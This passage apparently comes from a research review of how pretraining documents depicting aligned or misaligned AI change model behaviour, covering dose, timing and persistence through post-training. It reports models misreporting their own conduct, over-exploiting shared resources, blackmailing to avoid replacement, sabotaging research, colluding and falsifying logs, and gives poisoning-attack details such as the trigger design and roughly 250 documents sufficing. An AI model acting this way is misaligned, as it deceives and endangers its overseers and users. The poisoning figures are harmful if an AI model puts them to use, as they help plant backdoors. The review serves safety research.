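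### Misaligned AIs instead of exploitative people

The documents about misaligned AIs barely changed the model's beliefs about users, its personality scores or its alignment rating, but they did change how it fished. Ten of 15 groups collapsed, and in 11 runs the agent took more than its 10-ton share in the first month. It never wrote down a plan to mislead anyone, and it described its own catch as fair or cooperative in 101 of 102 decisions. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as honest greed, because the agent made false claims about its own conduct in 9 of the 15 runs.

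The comparison can't show that stories about bad people harm a model more than stories about bad machines, because the two corpora differ in much more than their subject. Each antisocial document presents exploitation as the norm for a whole population, while each document by Tice and colleagues describes what an AI does in one situation. The genres, scenarios and writers differ too. Tice and colleagues' documents may also be a weak example of their category, since they had only a modest effect even on the models the team pretrained from scratch.

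The result does rule out the simpler idea that any large amount of text about bad behaviour involving AI produces the same suspicious, deceptive model. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on matching documents about aligned AIs, though their paper concentrates on the misaligned ones. Comparing that model with the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs would show what the AI's conduct contributes under this training recipe, since both sets of documents are about AIs.

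### Negative tone on its own

Documents about exploitation are also unpleasant to read, so the model may have simply picked up a negative tone. Kumar and colleagues first tried to test this by training a model on factual accounts of accidents and crimes, but the accounts were so dispassionate that the trained model's replies were as positive in tone as the original model's.

They then had Gemma write emotional texts about good and bad luck, such as diaries, letters and radio call-ins. In one pair of events, a late frost either kills every bud in a vineyard or misses it by a hundred metres of altitude. Nobody is at fault in any of the events. A language model rated the misfortune texts −1.69 and the fortune texts +1.63 on a scale from −2 to +2. Gemma often wrote the instruction about fault into the texts, and variants of "there was no one to blame" appeared in 64% of the misfortune documents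 until the researchers deleted them.

Tone has some effect, since the misfortune model became less generous, but it did not become suspicious. It attributed negative intent to almost no benign requests, and 4% of its descriptions of what a user probably wanted mentioned manipulation or similar motives, compared with 36% for the antisocial model. In one version of the trust game, it sent $2.50 where the original model sent $3.50, although it predicted that it would get just as much back. It also gave less in a game where the other player couldn't return anything.

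This control is weaker than the others. It has one seed per model, and diaries differ from policy briefs in more than sentiment. It also has no usable fishing result, because the misfortune model, when asked about its catch, tended to write a long, mournful story, often without a number. It is still unknown whether negative tone alone would have led the model to empty the lake.

### Subject, conduct and sentiment

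Conduct has the best support of the labels here. The prosocial and antisocial corpora describe the same people doing the same tasks, yet the models trained on them behave very differently. The case for separating sentiment from conduct is reasonable but weaker. Sorting documents mainly by sentiment would group the antisocial reports, the misfortune diaries and many stories about treacherous machines as "negative", even though each of the three changed the model in a different way.

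The evidence on whether it matters whom a document describes is the least complete, because no corpus keeps the conduct the same and changes who is responsible for it. Someone could write one from the same outlines. In the product manager's article, for example, the assistant would inflate the milestones to deceive the executives, without the manager's knowledge. Four corpora, one for each combination of a helpful or exploitative person and a helpful or exploitative AI, would show whether the effect on the model depends on who is responsible for the conduct.

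There are some signs that it matters whom a document describes. Antisocial training lowered the amount Qwen expected back from AI users by $3.56, but from people in general by only $1.57. With the assistant kept neutral, the drops were $3.98 and $2.46. The standard errors are above a dollar in each case, so this is only suggestive.

On the other hand, the model's own conduct got much worse after training on documents about what humans do. It lied first and helped more with malicious requests, which looks more like imitation than distrust. If it had learned only that people are untrustworthy, it might have fished cautiously or refused more requests. Kumar and colleagues checked whether a change of persona could explain their results by pushing the models' internal activity along directions associated with characters such as "saboteur" and "altruist". None of these directions changed the amount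 of money sent by more than 24 cents, while the prosocial and antisocial models differed by $1.66. But this test measured only money and beliefs, so it is weak evidence about the lying.

A labelling scheme that includes only documents that depict AI may be too narrow. A filter that looks only for misbehaving AI would keep every report on how criminals use chatbots. Such reports aren't necessarily dangerous, since real ones rarely claim that most users are exploitative, and Kumar and colleagues exaggerated the contrast on purpose. When they asked five leading commercial models why people use AI, all five put legitimate self-interest first. Still, a column for how the text portrays the people around the AI would take little work to add, and the evidence for it is already better than for genre or endorsement.

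### Which AI the document is about

The scheme applied to Marrow also labels the kind of AI depicted. The closest evidence on whether this matters comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research and changed only the AI's name. The model misbehaved considerably more often under other, randomly chosen names than under "Claude", though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

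Kutasov and colleagues think that a different name detaches the model from the Claude character that post-training made safe, so it falls back on what it learned about AIs in general during pretraining. If so, the good behaviour depends partly on the name, and documents about Claude might shape different expectations from documents about other AIs. That would be a reason to record which AI a text depicts.

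However, changing a name in a prompt does not change the model's weights. It shows which of the model's existing tendencies the name brings out, while labels are meant to predict what happens when the model trains on documents about one AI and then acts as another. At least two accounts fit the result equally well. The model might keep separate expectations for each AI it has read about, so a novel about Marrow would teach it mostly about Marrow. Or it might have one shared idea of how AIs behave, which every document shapes, with post-training adding good conduct for Claude. A label for which AI a document describes would be essential on the first account and nearly useless on the second. The result may also arise just because a random name makes the scenario look more like fiction.

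Other results from Kutasov and colleagues are mixed. Their stories about fictional AIs reduced misbehaviour in Claude models, so training on stories about one AI can change how another behaves. But their models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, as did the later Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote some documents about Claude and others about AIs in general. Comparing the effects of the two would be close to the right experiment, but they don't report that comparison.

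One study, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), did vary identity during training. It examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice, starts to misbehave in general. Qwen2.5-32B normally trains with an opening line that identifies it as Qwen. Removing this line during training reduced the later misalignment on all three datasets, and by more than half for financial advice. This suggests that a model generalises more from bad conduct when the training text ties that conduct to the model's own identity. The evidence is indirect, because the model was learning from an assistant's replies and not from documents about some other AI. If the identity line was absent in training but present in the tests, that mismatch might also explain part of the drop.

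A direct test would be relatively easy for this field, because swapping a name is the easiest way to make a matched corpus. An experimenter could write three versions of the same documents about a misbehaving AI, one about Claude, one about an invented system and one about "AI systems" in general, then train a separate model on each version and test every model under all three names. If documents about the invented system changed a model's behaviour only when it was tested under that system's name, the label for whom a document describes would be worth keeping. Several invented names would be better than one, because a model has already learned a great deal about Claude, and even a made-up name can carry associations from earlier training.

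## How much text in a category does it take to change behaviour?

Most experiments so far compared a model trained on one amount of text from a category with a model trained on none. That can show that a category matters, but a developer also needs to know how much text it takes to change behaviour. To find out, researchers train models on several amounts, or doses, of the text and plot the disposition score against the dose. The shape of this dose-response curve affects how carefully people need to apply the label.

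### Four shapes

Suppose stories about treacherous machines make up 1% of a corpus and raise the misalignment rate by 10 points. A developer builds a filter that catches 90% of them, which leaves 0.1%. With invented figures, the result depends on the curve like this:

| Shape | How the effect changes with dose | Points that remain after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every extra document adds the same amount | 1 |
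| Threshold | Nothing happens below 0.2%, then the effect appears | 0 |
| Saturating | The first few documents do most of the work | 7 |
| Reversing | The effect peaks at a low dose and then shrinks | 12 |

(The saturating row assumes an effect of 10.5·d/(d + 0.05) points at a dose of d per cent.)

If the effect grows linearly with the amount of text, a filter that misses a tenth of the stories leaves a tenth of the effect. If the effect saturates early, the filter has to be nearly perfect to achieve much, and it matters mostly whether the corpus contains the category at all. If the effect appears only above a threshold, a sloppy filter can be enough, but an experiment that uses too little text can make the category look irrelevant. If the effect reverses as the amount of text grows, nobody can call the category harmful or harmless without stating the amount, and removing part of it may make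 the model worse.

A smooth curve relating behaviour to the amount of text in a category (the dose) is better evidence of a causal effect than a single comparison, because chance differences between runs are unlikely to follow the order of the doses. But anything that comes with the category, such as a grim tone, also increases with the dose, so the curve would look the same if only the tone mattered. Training time can cause the same problem if it increases with the dose, as it may have when Li and colleagues added 4chan posts. A better design uses two matched corpora at every dose and checks whether the gap between their curves widens as the dose increases.

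### Beliefs and money at five doses

Kumar and colleagues ran a series of this kind with their documents about exploitative AI users. These documents made up 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100% of the training tokens, and ordinary web text made up the rest. They tested both the original antisocial corpus and the version that keeps the assistant neutral, with three runs at each dose and the same number of training steps in every run. Within each series, the larger doses contained all the documents from the smaller ones, so a difference between doses can't come from a lucky choice of documents at one of them.

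At 1%, the stream contained roughly 120 antisocial documents, and the model was trained on them about three times. With either corpus, the models then endorsed the antisocial account of AI users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. The exact match between the corpora is less remarkable than it looks, because each figure comes from 30 questions and three runs. The full corpora raised endorsement to 98% and 100%. A hundredth of the full dose therefore produced about 60% of the full effect, so the response saturates strongly.

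In a trust game with a stranger, the amount of money the models sent changed differently from their beliefs. At 1%, the models sent $4.38 after training on the original antisocial documents and $5.41 after training on the ones with a neutral assistant, even though the two corpora had the same effect on belief. At 100%, they sent $3.51 and $4.88. Between 1% and 100%, belief rose by more than 30 points, while the amount sent fell by less than a dollar. Measuring only beliefs would therefore give a poor idea of how much text it takes to change behaviour.

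The money results are too noisy to show much about the shape of their curve, though. On a later version of the same test, the standard errors at full dose were about a dollar. The series also didn't include the malicious requests or the fishing game, where antisocial training had its most worrying effects, so nobody knows whether 120 documents would lead a model to empty the lake in that game.

Kumar and colleagues don't claim to have found a minimum amount, and their design couldn't identify one, because a higher share of antisocial text also meant more distinct documents and less web text. A run that repeated the same 120 documents until they made up 10% of the stream would help separate the effect of share from that of variety. The early saturation may also be specific to this corpus. Its documents repeat one claim, so a model can learn it from a few of them. Real articles about AI contain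 many different claims, and a model might need far more of them.

### Larger document sets at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues also found that more text helps. They trained experimental models on different-sized sets of documents about Claude's constitution, gave each a small amount of chat training, and compared their scores on the blackmail test and on open-ended questions about values. A large set that emphasized positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They expect the trend to continue with larger sets.

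The smaller sets were not random subsets of the larger ones, and their contents differed slightly, so size and content changed together. Kutasov and colleagues doubt that this made a noticeable difference. They may be right, but their report also shows that content can matter a lot: one rewriting step accounted for most of the effect of their advice data. Using random subsets of the largest set would separate the effect of size from that of content, and it would take little extra work because the documents already exist.

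Their chat data shows why a curve for one category is a poor guide to another. When the transcripts showed an assistant facing a temptation like those in the tests, increasing them from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered the misalignment rate from roughly 3% to 1%. The ethical-advice transcripts needed only 3 million tokens to reach the same rate. A developer who had only the curve for the temptation transcripts would have kept adding more of them. There is no comparable pair of curves for two kinds of documents about AI.

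### Early and late text

The position of text in training can matter as much as the amount. Tice and colleagues trained some models on their synthetic documents throughout, some only during midtraining, and some only in a short final stage before post-training. These are the misalignment rates of the resulting base models, all of which also trained on ordinary text:

| Synthetic documents | When | Synthetic tokens | Article questions | Textbook questions |
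|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 45% | 40% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% |
| Misaligned AI | Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% |
| Aligned AI | Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% |

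The late runs used about a tenth of the synthetic text and had larger effects in both directions. Even half a billion tokens may be more than necessary, because most models reached their final rates fairly early in midtraining. (Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, so some of that early change may come from learning the format of the test.)

Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up 16 points less misaligned in the table than the midtraining-only model. Both got the same half a billion tokens in midtraining, and the main difference is that the first had already trained on 5 billion tokens of misaligned text. Taken at face value, more text about misaligned AIs weakened the effect. This is weak evidence, though, because each condition had only one run and the two models come from separate pretraining runs.

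Readers of an early version of the paper asked whether results like these depend on the order of the training text or only on its content. One proposed training an ordinary pretrained model on the same number of the same documents. The proposal was mainly meant to test how well the effects last, but it would help here too. The late runs come close to this experiment and suggest that a base model doesn't need to see such documents from the start. They don't isolate the effect of order, because the amount of text also changed.

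The midtraining and final-stage runs use the same documents in the same amount, but they differ in concentration as well as position. The documents made up about 1% of the text in midtraining and half of the text in the final stage, which lasted only a billion tokens. An experimenter could separate the effects of concentration and position by inserting a concentrated block of documents early in midtraining and following it with ordinary text.

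Other experiments make position the more likely explanation. In the shipping experiments by Baines and colleagues, the late examples that overrode the charter came to fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million tokens of midtraining documents. This imbalance held across several model sizes, and the choice of fine-tuning examples changed behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining text. However, the late examples demonstrated the task itself, and demonstrations probably affect behaviour more per token than documents about the task.

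*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety measures, such as adding annotated unsafe text, began, and found that the best starting point depended on how the models generated text. With the usual method, models were safest when the measures began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With another method, called SafeBeam, models were easiest to steer towards safe answers when the measures began earliest. A later start presumably also left room for less of the safety text, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate here too.

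Studies should therefore report when in training the text was added, as well as how much. In the table above, misaligned documents made up one per cent of the corpus in both the weakest treatment that used them and one of the stronger ones.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

The experiment with 4chan posts shows that even the direction of an effect can depend on when researchers measure it. Li and colleagues rated the toxicity of their models' output from 0 to 100. Before any correction, adding toxic text did what one would fear. The base model trained on clean text scored 41.4 on one standard set of prompts, and the model with 10% toxic text scored 49.5. After further training, the order changed:

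| Toxic share of pretraining text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on example conversations | 39.3 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| After training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.3 |

Toxicity falls until the share of toxic text reaches 10 to 15%, then starts to climb. The curve for example conversations is shallow and may be noise, since Li and colleagues trained only two models at each share. The dip after preference training is much larger, at 12 points. They found a similar dip when they used steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. With weak steering, the clean model scored 36.3 for toxicity and the model trained with 10% toxic text scored 16.3, though the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well.

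Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly and confuses it with other concepts, so pushing against it damages other abilities. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from that of the clean model. This explanation accounts for the fall but not the later rise. The extra training that came with the extra posts can't easily explain the rise either, because training also increased during the fall.

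If depictions of AI work the same way, a label such as "misaligned" would predict opposite effects for a base model and a finished assistant. Whether they do is very uncertain, because a single sentence can be recognisably toxic, whereas whether an AI is deceiving someone often depends on the rest of the story. Tice and colleagues report one hint that they do. After post-training, their model trained with misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned than the model trained without them, and they suggest the same explanation. Their models trained with misaligned documents late in training didn't benefit in this way, so the amount of bad text can't be the only factor.

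### Count or share?

Most of these experiments measure dose as a share of tokens. This makes sense if a model averages over its training text, so that a bigger corpus dilutes any one category. But a model might need a fixed number of examples, whatever else is in the corpus. If 1% is the right dose of good examples, a developer with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have to write 150 billion tokens of them. If half a billion tokens are enough for any corpus, the job would cost a few hundred dollars at the prices Tice and colleagues paid. They leave open whether a fixed amount would be enough.

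The best evidence for counting documents comes from computer security. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which someone plants documents on the web to give a model a hidden flaw. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size.

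The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It failed with 100. The threshold therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution.

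Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the flaw, which fits the idea that later text counts for more. When Souly and colleagues packed more of the planted documents into each training batch, it took more of those documents for the attack to work. They suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate training updates. If the same is true of documents about AI, concentrating them in Tice and colleagues' final stage should have made each one less effective, which would strengthen the case that the stage's effect came from its timing.

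Souly and colleagues' result does not show that 250 stories about treacherous machines are enough to corrupt a model. In their experiments, no other document contained the trigger phrase, so none taught the model a different response to it. An ordinary corpus, however, contains plenty of other text about AI that can counteract a story about a machine that lies, and a larger corpus contains more of it. For a disposition, the relevant quantity may therefore be the category's share of text about AI, rather than the number of documents or the category's share of the whole corpus. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of all tokens but about 10% of tokens in documents that were either synthetic or flagged by the blocklist. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

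Results can also differ across model sizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. This reduced misalignment in a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion. The researchers suspect the training settings were responsible. If so, anyone comparing doses would first have to tune those settings at each size.

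To find out whether the number of documents depicting AI or their share of the corpus matters, an experimenter could train one model on 1,000 documents about misaligned AIs in a small corpus, a second on the same 1,000 in a corpus ten times as large, and a third on 10,000 in the large corpus. The first two models should behave alike if the number matters, and the first and third should if the share matters. The rest of each corpus would need to include the normal amount of writing about AI, or there would be no other depictions to offset these documents.

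The answer also affects how annotators should look for a category. They usually label a random sample, which works well for estimating shares. But if documents average 1,000 tokens, 250 documents make up only about one in a million of a 260-billion-token corpus, and a random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. If the effect of some depictions of AI does depend on the number of documents rather than their share, researchers will have to search for those documents instead of sampling.

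## Do the effects survive post-training and show up in realistic tests?

Most results so far come from base models or models with only a short round of fine-tuning. The assistants people use go through much more post-training, and people give them conversations and long tasks with tools instead of two-option questions. A category that changes a base model's answers may make no difference to the finished assistant, or may have the opposite effect. The studies that have checked suggest that researchers can validate a category only for a particular disposition, model and stage of training.

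### A label that changes sign

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training: two passes over about 2.15 million example conversations, then training on some 270,000 pairs of replies with the better one marked. They left out reinforcement learning. Then they repeated the article and textbook questions, once with only instructions on how to answer and once with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) AI assistant. These are the misalignment rates:

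| Documents about AI | When | Article questions, instructions only | Article questions, HHH prompt | Textbook questions, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (unfiltered) | – | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Ordinary text after the blocklist | – | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added | Throughout | 27% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added | Midtraining only | 45% | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI added | Final stage only | 46% | 43% | 38% |
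| Aligned AI added | Throughout | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned AI added | Midtraining only | 24% | 14% | 13% |
| Aligned AI added | Final stage only | 15% | 9% | 9% |

Post-training didn't erase the effect of the documents. With the HHH prompt, the model trained on aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 25 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. But ordinary training can produce a rate just as low. OLMo 2 7B, an older open model of similar size that can't have trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same prompt.

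Compared with ordinary text, the misaligned documents lowered the rate by 13 points when the model trained on them throughout, but raised it by 9 when it trained on them only in midtraining or only in the final stage. An annotator would give the documents the same label in all three cases. In the base models, all three treatments had raised the rate on the article questions, so the decrease appeared only after post-training.

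Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away, as with the 4chan posts. The result could also come from differences between pretraining runs. The two models with late documents started from the same pretrained weights as the unfiltered model, while the model with documents throughout came from a separate run. The effect changes sign only in the model from the separate run, and a new run on ordinary text might also have scored well below 34%.

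Comparing the aligned documents with the misaligned ones avoids this problem. With the HHH prompt, the aligned documents gave the lower rate at every stage, by roughly 12 points when they ran throughout training, 28 in midtraining and 33 in the final stage. The gaps in the base models were 42, 61 and 73 points, so post-training removed between half and three quarters of each. This is consistent evidence that the AI's behaviour is worth labelling, but whether a developer should delete the misaligned documents depends on how they compare with ordinary text.

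Post-training also weakened the case for adding aligned documents late in training. In the base models, late documents had worked best, with rates of 6% and 1%. After post-training, with instructions only, those rates rose to 24% and 15%, while documents throughout training gave 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly concern users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, and the aligned documents, which concern AIs that might deceive people or seek power. If they are right, a developer with better-matched safety examples would keep more of the benefit.

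Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" to the bare instructions raised the unfiltered model's rate from 35% to 41%, but the filtered model's rate stayed at 31%. This fits the role-play account of how depictions work, because the role of an AI seems to have worsened the rate only for the model trained on a normal amount of text about AIs. However, the same sentence lowered the rate in OLMo 2, so this isn't a general effect of ordinary web text.

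The documents also affected some dispositions much less than others. Post-training removed most of the differences between models in Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy on the personality test, and Tice and colleagues describe the remaining differences as inconclusive.

### Harmless and harmful further training

Companies often train a finished model further for a particular use. Earlier research suggested that this can bring back behaviour from pretraining that post-training had suppressed but not removed. Tice and colleagues tested for this by training their assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. This is reassuring about ordinary commercial fine-tuning, but training on multiple-choice questions and code is unlikely to change how a model treats its overseers.

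No pretraining text consistently protected models from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful answer leads to broader misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and had GPT-4o grade the models' answers to open questions. All four became broadly misaligned on each dataset. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained with aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship".

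The aligned documents therefore changed how often a model chose a misaligned action, but not how easily bad examples could corrupt it. A developer who sells access to fine-tuning may care more about vulnerability to corruption, and nobody has validated the label for that purpose. The corrupted models scored much higher on the two-option questions, which is some evidence that those questions measure more than recall of the documents.

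### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether these results carry over to something closer to a commercial product. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents, and gave the third no such training.

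All three models then had the same reasoning training, first on example solutions, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The finished models performed about as well as each other on difficult science questions and programming contests, so general ability is unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

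On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best, as expected, followed by the model trained on neither kind of document and then the one trained on misaligned documents. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than the small models in the original study. Unlike those models, they reasoned before answering.

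In contrast, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven chat tests. One of these five used conversations from real ChatGPT traffic, selected because they tend to elicit deception, and had another model look for deception in the tested model's reasoning. Others measured whether replies followed OpenAI's published rules and whether a model would remove safety checks to meet a target. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both models matched or beat the model trained without these documents on all seven tests.

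In the agentic tests, a model could secretly break rules while carrying out a task, or cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution. The model trained with aligned documents did best on tests of collusion between agents and of falsified logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document. The three models' average scores across all the tests didn't differ significantly. Each version had only one run, so the rankings on individual tests could easily be due to chance.

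Korbak and colleagues write that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. But the ordering on the original questions survived that training, so reinforcement learning can't have removed everything the models learned from the documents. The results fit better with an effect that fades as the tests become less like the documents. Even that is uncertain, because the tests also differ in what they measure. A story about an AI that refuses to deceive its overseers may have little bearing on whether a model games a unit test, however realistic the test is. Korbak and colleagues also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

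### Topic or behaviour?

The chat results are hard to explain by whether the documents depict aligned or misaligned AI. If training on either kind improves on the baseline by a similar amount, the cause is probably something the documents share, and both kinds are about AI alignment. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, and that this mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well. A model might then be more likely to notice, for example, that a proposed change would weaken human oversight.

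If they are right, the useful label for chat behaviour would be "discusses AI alignment", and filtering out the whole topic would delete helpful text. One would conclude the opposite from the base models, where removing almost all text about AI lowered the misalignment rate.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement depends on the documents' topic, because the baseline model skipped the document stage. Any 340 million tokens of varied prose might have had some effect on the later training. A fourth version, trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated topic such as bridge maintenance, would show how much the topic matters.

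Many documents in both sets also describe AIs under observation, so the model may have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, a possibility Korbak and colleagues raise. Some of the misaligned documents are also warnings, such as the news feature OpenAI printed about an AI monitor that stays silent about a security flaw. A reasoning model could learn the warning as easily as the behaviour.

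Better evidence on topic comes from a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the original experiment. O'Brien, who worked on both, said that after the aligned documents failed to prevent emergent misalignment, they wanted to make a model's good character robust to later training that accidentally favours a bad one.

In that follow-up, O'Brien and colleagues used documents to confine unsafe behaviour to contexts with an invented marker. They then trained their 120-billion-parameter model to give risky advice with the marker in its prompt, and tested it without the marker. Misalignment was about 32 points lower than in a model trained without such documents on questions like those in the advice data, and 20 points lower on broader tests.

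They also made three sets of control documents that kept the marker but left out the unsafe behaviour. In one, the AI behaves well in both contexts. In the other two, the special context makes it relate every request to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. These documents still lowered misalignment, by about 9 points on the advice questions and 13 on the broader tests. Roughly two thirds of the benefit on the broader tests appeared without any depiction of unsafe behaviour.

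The balance changed when O'Brien and colleagues taught the risky advice through reinforcement learning instead of examples. The three control sets then failed to contain the misalignment, while a mixture of documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour contained it in every run. In a 550-billion-parameter model trained on examples, on the other hand, documents about safe behaviour did about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. So the same distinction mattered a little, a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model and the type of post-training. (None of this makes the method the best available. Simply telling the model during training that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice worked as well or better in most of the comparisons.)

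### Why Anthropic's gains lasted

Kutasov and colleagues report a result that seems to be the opposite of OpenAI's. They trained four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's main models. They trained the baseline on general chat and agent transcripts, and the second version on documents about Claude's constitution and then the same transcripts. For the other two, they followed the documents with better chat data, about harmlessness in one case and Claude's values in the other.

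Then all four versions went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. The advantage of the constitutional documents lasted through this stage on the honeypot tests, on questions about the constitution and on an automated audit of the model's conduct. The models also kept improving, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. The cleanest comparison is between the first two versions, which differ only in the documents.

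The two laboratories' experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the documents | One high-stakes choice by an AI | Claude's values and character |
| AI described | Mostly invented systems | Often Claude, the assistant in training |
| Comparison | Aligned, misaligned or no documents | Constitutional documents or none |
| Example conversations | No safety training | A small amount of safety data |
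| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Harmlessness |

The type of reinforcement learning seems the most likely explanation for the different results. Anthropic's tasks rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game its scoring in tasks that encourage it.

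Baines and colleagues found some evidence that the effects survive post-training, using their invented shipping world. They midtrained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on the charter, then taught it the task on cases where the charter and profit agree. When the model learned from worked examples, the charter documents produced a 34% uplift in charter-following over the control. When it learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the uplift was only 8%, and both the model and the control came to prefer profit. The reward hadn't favoured profit over the charter, so even neutral reinforcement learning can weaken a motive learned from earlier documents.

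The model trained on the charter retained its knowledge of the charter better than its tendency to follow it. In versions that reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A test of what the model remembered from its documents would not have detected this change.

But the content of the documents could also explain why Anthropic's gains lasted. Anthropic's documents describe a whole character and give reasons for its behaviour, often using the finished assistant's name. A model that later acts as Claude may apply them more readily than stories about unrelated monitors and research agents.

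The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic didn't train a version on documents about a badly behaved Claude. Its results show that the documents helped, but not whether the good behaviour in them was the reason. OpenAI's chat results also show that documents about AI helped. Both laboratories used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and in OpenAI's test, aligned documents worked better than either misaligned documents or no documents.

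To find the cause, someone would have to train models on each set of documents and then put them through each kind of reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's documents kept their effect after harmlessness training, their content would matter less than what the later training rewards. The experiment should include constitutional documents rewritten so that Claude violates its principles, because neither study tested them.

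### Compassion for animals

Animal welfare is a useful subject for testing persistence because ordinary post-training rarely mentions it. If documents about it lose their effect, direct conflict with the later examples is an unlikely cause. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 documents in favour of animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on general instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

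| Score on the 26-question animal welfare test | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage fell from 36 points to 6, and then to almost nothing. The starting advantage was partly a matter of quantity, because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of text about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million. (The second trained only on the short answers.)

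Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, and the second model gained 10 points without any new text about animals, so the table does not show that compassion simply fades with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of the data is involved. Because the comparison is between two ways of presenting similar content, it can show that documents lost their advantage over chats, but not that the category "favours animals" stopped mattering.

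Their comparison with matched documents on urban density is closer to a test of the category. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, and the difference remained after general instruction training, although the test of compassion towards people has only 15 questions.

Tice and colleagues found more persistent effects than Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who suggest that the order of training may be responsible, because they did their own document training after a model had already become an assistant. Order can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from base Llama in their experiment linking compassion to AI, and training on example conversations still greatly reduced the compassion scores. The amount of text also differed, since Tice and colleagues used half a billion tokens of synthetic documents even in their smallest treatments.

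In that experiment, training on examples reduced compassion, but reinforcement learning for generally helpful replies did not. Baines and colleagues found the reverse, with the motive surviving training on examples better than reinforcement learning. The two settings have little in common, but together they suggest that saying any category "survives reinforcement learning" is too broad. What the later training rewards and how much of it there is probably matter more than the method.

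### Positive traits in Gemini

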